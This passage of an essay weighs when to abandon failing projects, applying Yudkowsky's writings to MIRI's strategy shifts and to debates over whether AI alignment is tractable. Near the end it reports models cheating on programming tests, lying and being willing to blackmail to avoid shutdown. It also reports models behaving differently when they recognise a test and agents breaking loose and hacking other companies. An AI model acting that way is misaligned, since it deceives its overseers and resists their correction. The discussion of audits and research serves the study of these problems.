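One of Yudkowsky's 2007 replies helps reconcile them. Nigel, a commenter who had interviewed Serin the year before, thought it was fine for Serin to keep trying, since his future depended on it. But Nigel thought Serin was trying the wrong things, and should have declared bankruptcy, found a job, and offered the houses back to the lenders before they foreclosed. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that the skill is "to lose certain specific hopes under specific conditions", not to lose all hope.

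On this reading, Serin should have given up hope of getting rich from property but kept his hope of a decent life. Likewise, a scientist working on a problem that seems impossible should give up each method as it fails but keep working on the problem. The situations also differ, because Serin had ordinary alternatives and a lot of evidence that his plan was failing, while the person in the 2008 essays doesn't yet understand the problem and thinks that leaving it unsolved would be worse than wasting his life.

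This removes most of the conflict. But applying the 2007 advice requires at least a rough idea of the chances, and in 2008 Yudkowsky writes that someone attempting the impossible "might even be justified in refusing to use probabilities", because any estimate would be wildly unstable. He may be right, but without an estimate it is hard to know when to stop. The exception for special occasions is also hard to apply, because high stakes are a legitimate reason to accept a small chance, but people who are attached to a project will claim that its stakes are high. Serin could have said that he just didn't see a way out of debt yet. The 2008 essays contain some reasons for him to hesitate, such as the warning against easy solutions, but Yudkowsky doesn't say in them how many years of failure are enough.

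### How to tell from the inside

The reader in the 2011 thread who asked for a practical gauge offered three signs that it was time to stop. The first, failing to find ten people who think the plan is a good idea, would not have helped much in Yudkowsky's two cases. Serin could have found ten people at a real-estate seminar, and much of Wall Street was copying LTCM. It also matters what the people judging the plan stand to gain. One commenter on the 2007 post thought it could make sense to ignore discouragement from a rival who would gain if you quit. But the bank that turned Serin down for the ninth mortgage would have made money if he succeeded, so he had good reason to listen.

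The reader's next sign was that the project takes up most of your thoughts, makes you miserable and still brings terrible returns. This is sensible, but it would have come too late for LTCM. The last sign was that the project harms someone else at least half as much as it helps you. This tests fairness more than the chance of success, but it could well have stopped Serin, whose lenders stood to lose far more than he had.

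A stopping rule fixed in advance depends less on mood. In *When should I quit research?*, a working scientist describes deciding to leave research if the evidence made it 90 percent likely that they were in the bottom half of researchers. The calculation assumes that an average researcher succeeds about once in five attempts, then updates on the scientist's own record. It gave a 77 percent chance of being in the bottom half, so the scientist stayed. Reaching 90 percent would take twelve failures. The rule is admirably clear, but the scientist chose the threshold and found the starting assumption by trial and error. Someone desperate to continue could choose a more generous assumption and get a longer deadline.

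Time limits may be easier to set than they look. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports research on when to abandon a project that has neither succeeded nor clearly failed. The best stopping time depends mainly on how quickly new projects come along and how quickly successes arrive. If the chance of success is below about 50 percent, it hardly affects the stopping time.

In a simple model, the best time to give up on a project depends little on how many projects are workable. Suppose that workable projects take a year to succeed on average but could succeed at any moment, that the rest never succeed, and that finding a new project takes six months. To get the most successes per year in the long run, the best time to drop a project is after about 10 months without success if 1 percent of projects are workable, and after about 12 months if 30 percent are. The difference is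 small because a low success rate makes the next project less attractive as well as the current one. If finding a new project takes two years instead, the limit at 1 percent rises to about 18 months.

The model is useful to someone who can't tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent one. But it assumes that the next project will be about as good as this one. A dying patient has no next project, and neither does someone who believes that only one problem matters, so they can't use the model to set a deadline.

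Even a good rule can be dangerous to follow. If LTCM had promised to sell after losing a fifth of its capital, it would have had to sell during the panic of August 1998. A rule triggered by losses would not have stopped Serin from buying the houses, though a limit on how much he could borrow might have.

Another test is to write down why the plan should work and stop when that reason no longer holds. Commenting on *Just Lose Hope Already*, omalleyt argued that if your original reason turns out to be false, you should almost certainly give up, since you are unlikely to have been right by accident. Another commenter, Jiro, objected that the stated reason may be a poorly worded version of a sound hunch. That does happen, but a person who keeps finding new reasons for the same plan should be worried. This test works better than the others on Yudkowsky's cases, since Serin would have had a warning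 when the market stalled, and LTCM's partners when the price gaps began to shrink.

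## Giving up and persevering in AI alignment research

*Just Lose Hope Already* doesn't mention AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. But Yudkowsky and MIRI later had to decide whether to abandon their own alignment research, and their decisions show how he applies his advice to a failing project of his own.

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new way to build AI. Developers usually train AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge set of numbers little by little to improve the system's answers. Nobody designs the result by hand, so it is hard to tell what the system is aiming at. MIRI wanted foundations that did not depend on this method and that made a system's thinking easier to inspect.

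MIRI (2020) reported in its December update that this project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had done the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

One reason was speed, because researchers need a solution before someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A year earlier MIRI had still felt it was making "steady progress", but that may be too slow to meet the deadline. If AGI arrives in 15 years, a method certain to work in 30 is useless, while one with a 5 percent chance of working within 10 is worth trying. Soares wrote that researchers whose work is going slowly enough are "better off giving up and pivoting to new projects".

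The other reason was that trying to rescue the research would take time away from looking for better plans. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and thought they might save the research by finding out what they had done wrong. Some of MIRI's staff tried to save the 2017 research, some moved to other experiments, and some left.

MIRI gave up on the research before it had found something better to work on. It also held no formal fundraiser that winter, and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. By contrast, Meriwether asked LTCM's investors for more money in September 1998, although MIRI could wait because it had already received more than $6 million that year. MIRI had kept most of the research secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it quit too early or too late.

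### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a much gloomier post, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore help it die with slightly more dignity. When an imaginary questioner asks whether this means accepting death and not fighting, he answers, "Don't be ridiculous." He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so work that makes survival more likely is dignified even if everyone will probably die anyway.

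The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. Doubling the odds always adds one bit to the log odds, but how much that bit raises the chance of survival depends on the starting chance.

| Chance at first | Odds at first | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
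| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 95% | 5 |

Someone who raises the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent will feel, if he thinks in percentages, that his work achieves almost nothing. Measured in bits, he has achieved as much as someone who raised an even chance to 67 percent. Ten such gains would bring 0.1 percent up to about 51 percent. Yudkowsky agrees that enough bits would mean survival, but he tells readers not to get their hopes up.

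The measure mostly changes how the work feels. Anything that raises the chance of survival also raises the log odds, so ranking actions by either gives the same order. The rankings can differ if someone averages bits over uncertain outcomes. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1 percent, and researchers can choose either a safe project that is certain to add one bit or a gamble that has a 1 percent chance of raising the chance of survival to 50 percent and otherwise does nothing. The gamble adds only about 0.1 bits on average, but it raises the overall chance of survival to 0.6 percent, while the safe project raises it to 0.2 percent. Researchers can avoid this mistake by working out the overall chance first and then converting it to bits.

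Yudkowsky values some bits more than others when he decides how hard to work. He said he had fought hardest when the chance of survival looked closer to 50 percent, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off. That makes sense, because a bit raises the chance of survival much more in the middle of the table than at the top. Still, even the top row is worth a lot of effort. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives on average.

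Much of the post is about a person with a clever scheme who wants to act as if it will work, because if it doesn't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky is suspicious of this, as he was in 2007 of people who appealed to small chances of avoiding the flaws in their plans, but here he gives more reasons. People who make one convenient assumption tend to make another when the next piece of bad news arrives. After three assumptions, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He also thinks that desperate schemes usually do harm and take resources from people who are preparing for the situation as it is. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because something unexpected went well and people were ready to use it.

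He is less convincing when he says that a scheme that seems to have a 40 percent chance of working in such an unfamiliar field really has none. He compares alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security, where things go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, but that is a reason to lower the estimate, not to make it zero. Taken literally, the rule would exclude almost any plan. It would mainly allow work that helps without being a plan to win, such as understanding AI systems better or warning people.

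He also reaches a different conclusion than he did in 2007, when he told people to abandon failing projects. In 2022 he wants them to keep working but stop believing that they will probably succeed.

Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he was joking. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke. In the post, Yudkowsky first agrees that it is a joke, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, and finally tells readers to decide by working out what is true. The pessimism was almost certainly sincere, because he had already written in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone. The official-sounding title was probably the joke, since MIRI was still looking for a strategy.

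### "Play to your outs"

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on the risks of AI, replied that Yudkowsky had the right strategy but the wrong slogan. "Dying with dignity" made Ladish think of a terminally ill patient who is peaceful and has stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will lose if he just tries to limit the damage, so he should work out which cards could still save him (his "outs") and play as if he might draw one.

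Ladish says that hope gets him up in the morning and need not distort his judgment. A good Magic player knows that he will lose most games from a bad position, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. This partly answers the worry that people who honestly expect to fail won't try very hard, but it rests on one man's experience, and Ladish admits that Yudkowsky's phrase may suit other people better.

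In 2008, Yudkowsky advised aiming to solve the problem, not merely to try. Another alignment researcher used this advice against him, imagining a man whose mother is starving inside a locked vault. The man should look for a plan that gets her out, while remembering that he will probably fail. If he looks for a dignified plan instead, he may be satisfied too soon.

Ladish acknowledges the risk that his slogan will lead people to bet everything on one convenient but unlikely assumption. He answers that people have to find a real out before they can play to it, and if they don't have one, they should spend their time looking. He also distinguishes a comfortable assumption from a necessary condition. Any plan that saves humanity will probably need several things to go right. Someone can reasonably work on one of them while thinking that the others are unlikely, because without that one the plan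 is certain to fail.

A commenter pointed out that a Magic player knows which cards are in his deck, while nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. A person who plays to the only out he can see may ruin several he hasn't noticed. Ladish thought the bigger danger was that too few people were trying to think of good plans, and he mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant pessimism. The commenter replied that a few people with destructive plans can do a lot of damage. Both dangers are real, but the commenter's matters more for drastic plans than for ordinary research, where a failed idea usually wastes only time.

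### MIRI's move to policy

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll a few months earlier, most of its researchers had estimated how soon AGI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years.

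MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to stop progress toward AI smarter than humans. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* states the objective as "Shut it Down". Bourgon wrote that MIRI changed its aim because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. This is Doug's corrected test from 2007, which compares a long shot with the best alternative rather than with zero. Bourgon also wrote that it would be a mistake to give up or to pile on optimistic assumptions.

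Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, recorded her disagreement in a footnote. She thought a push on policy and communications could help in the short term, but that in the longer term MIRI was better at research and should hire more people to do experiments. Much of this research would support regulation, for example by working out how to set safety standards and measure whether AI systems meet them. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. She and her colleagues disagreed mostly about what MIRI was good at and whom it could persuade, rather than about whether alignment was hopeless.

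A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on the problems it thinks someone must solve, since a pause is only useful if people do something with the extra time. Another reader answered that MIRI still sponsored some. Yudkowsky and Soares have a more radical answer, which Bourgon reported in January. They think people should find ways to make humans smarter, for example by copying human minds onto computers, and leave technical alignment to the smarter humans, rather than attempt it at humanity's present level of intelligence. This would require a very long pause.

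MIRI has kept to its new course. In its plans for 2026, MIRI (2025) said it would help other people raise the alarm and work out in detail how to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A comment written on MIRI's behalf on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says MIRI wants the freedom to try a bunch of "weird things" that each have a small chance of working. Trying many long shots is sensible because if twenty independent projects each have a 2 percent chance of success, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one will succeed. However, projects that all depend on the same governments are not independent.

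Yudkowsky's latest statements sound less resigned than the 2022 post. On 16 September 2026, a year after he and Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, they gave away 1,000 copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting", and added that "we need all hands on deck" (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). That autumn MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. The calls fit Thiergart's guess that people inside the companies would be open to persuasion, but the incidents may have persuaded them more than anyone's research did.

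### Researchers who think alignment is tractable

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, is among the more optimistic people in the field. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says he was nervous in early 2025, when new models cheated on programming tests, lied and were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote a worried internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

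Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI model gets a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. Another model judges the transcript. By this measure, the Claude model that Anthropic released in September 2025 behaved much better than the two from May, and the one from November was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. The remedies were fairly simple. Leike reports that behavior like the blackmail fell to "essentially 0" and stayed there after Anthropic added some training data aimed at it.

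A model might behave well only because it recognizes a test. Leike's team found that some training data was making one model more suspicious of tests. After the team removed that data, the model became less suspicious and behaved better. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that makes the model, and Leike calls the audits very imperfect.

Leike admits that researchers are still working on "easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models do. Nobody has solved alignment for models whose work people can't follow. He wants to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as his own team and more trustworthy, and have it solve that problem instead of tackling it directly. Claude already writes almost all of the team's research code. But the team made little progress in 2025 on training models for difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and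 much of alignment research consists of such tasks. Leike thinks they can get around this by having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results.

A reader of the essay objected that human scientists can correct each other because they make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Repeating a result won't expose an error that every copy shares. This is a serious problem for the plan, and more capable models might make it worse, because their mistakes would be harder for people to notice.

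Events since January are another reason not to read too much into the audits. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These agents were newer models from another company, so the incidents don't refute Leike's results, but they suggest that good scores in 2025 were a poor guide to how the next generation of agents would behave. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) had already argued in March that models were becoming more aligned, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

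Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned, as his colleague Leike does, but he is more worried than Leike about what comes next. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger responded that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Coxon left the industry altogether, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate, rather than fake, given the pressure it operates under.

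### What they disagree about

The main disagreement is about whether anyone can solve the technical problem in time. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records Yudkowsky's view that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signaled strong disagreement. Yet Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, so he is carrying on despite thinking the danger is large. At even odds, one bit of progress, which doubles the odds of survival, raises the chance of survival by 17 percentage points.

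Part of the dispute is about how long researchers would have with AI about as capable as they are. A critic of *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's case, complained that it relied on a very fast jump to superintelligence. The critic thought a three-year window would make it much harder to say who would win. Leike's plan needs such a window, and he concedes that automated research might make it short.

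Many researchers want both to slow AI down and to work on alignment. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that the alignment schemes of Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, had no chance of working in time. Christiano himself, interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent if companies go as fast as they can, and that he wants a pause in work on better algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, would have most people without technical skills work to win a slowdown or a pause within a year, but would keep some researchers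 on alignment in case that effort fails.

If survival requires both a pause and a technical solution, the two chances multiply. With a 20 percent chance of a pause and a 30 percent chance of solving alignment during it, the overall chance is 6 percent, and doubling either number doubles that to 12 percent. People should work on whichever chance they can raise by the larger factor, but it would be a mistake for everyone to abandon either one.

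People who argue about whether MIRI gave up are often talking about different projects. In 2020 MIRI gave up a research method that had failed, as a scientist should. In 2024 it gave up most of its hope in alignment research, at least for the people now working in the field, a decision Leike and Irving would dispute. Neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky has given up the aim of survival, despite the title he chose in 2022.

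After three years of slow work, MIRI could tell that its method was failing. It is harder to judge the whole field, because researchers can test only the models they have, and the most important result may come from a system too powerful to correct. Leike could keep seeing better audits until the method fails, while Yudkowsky could keep expecting disaster however good the audits get. Both would be easier to hold accountable if they said in advance which results, from models people can still control, would change their minds.
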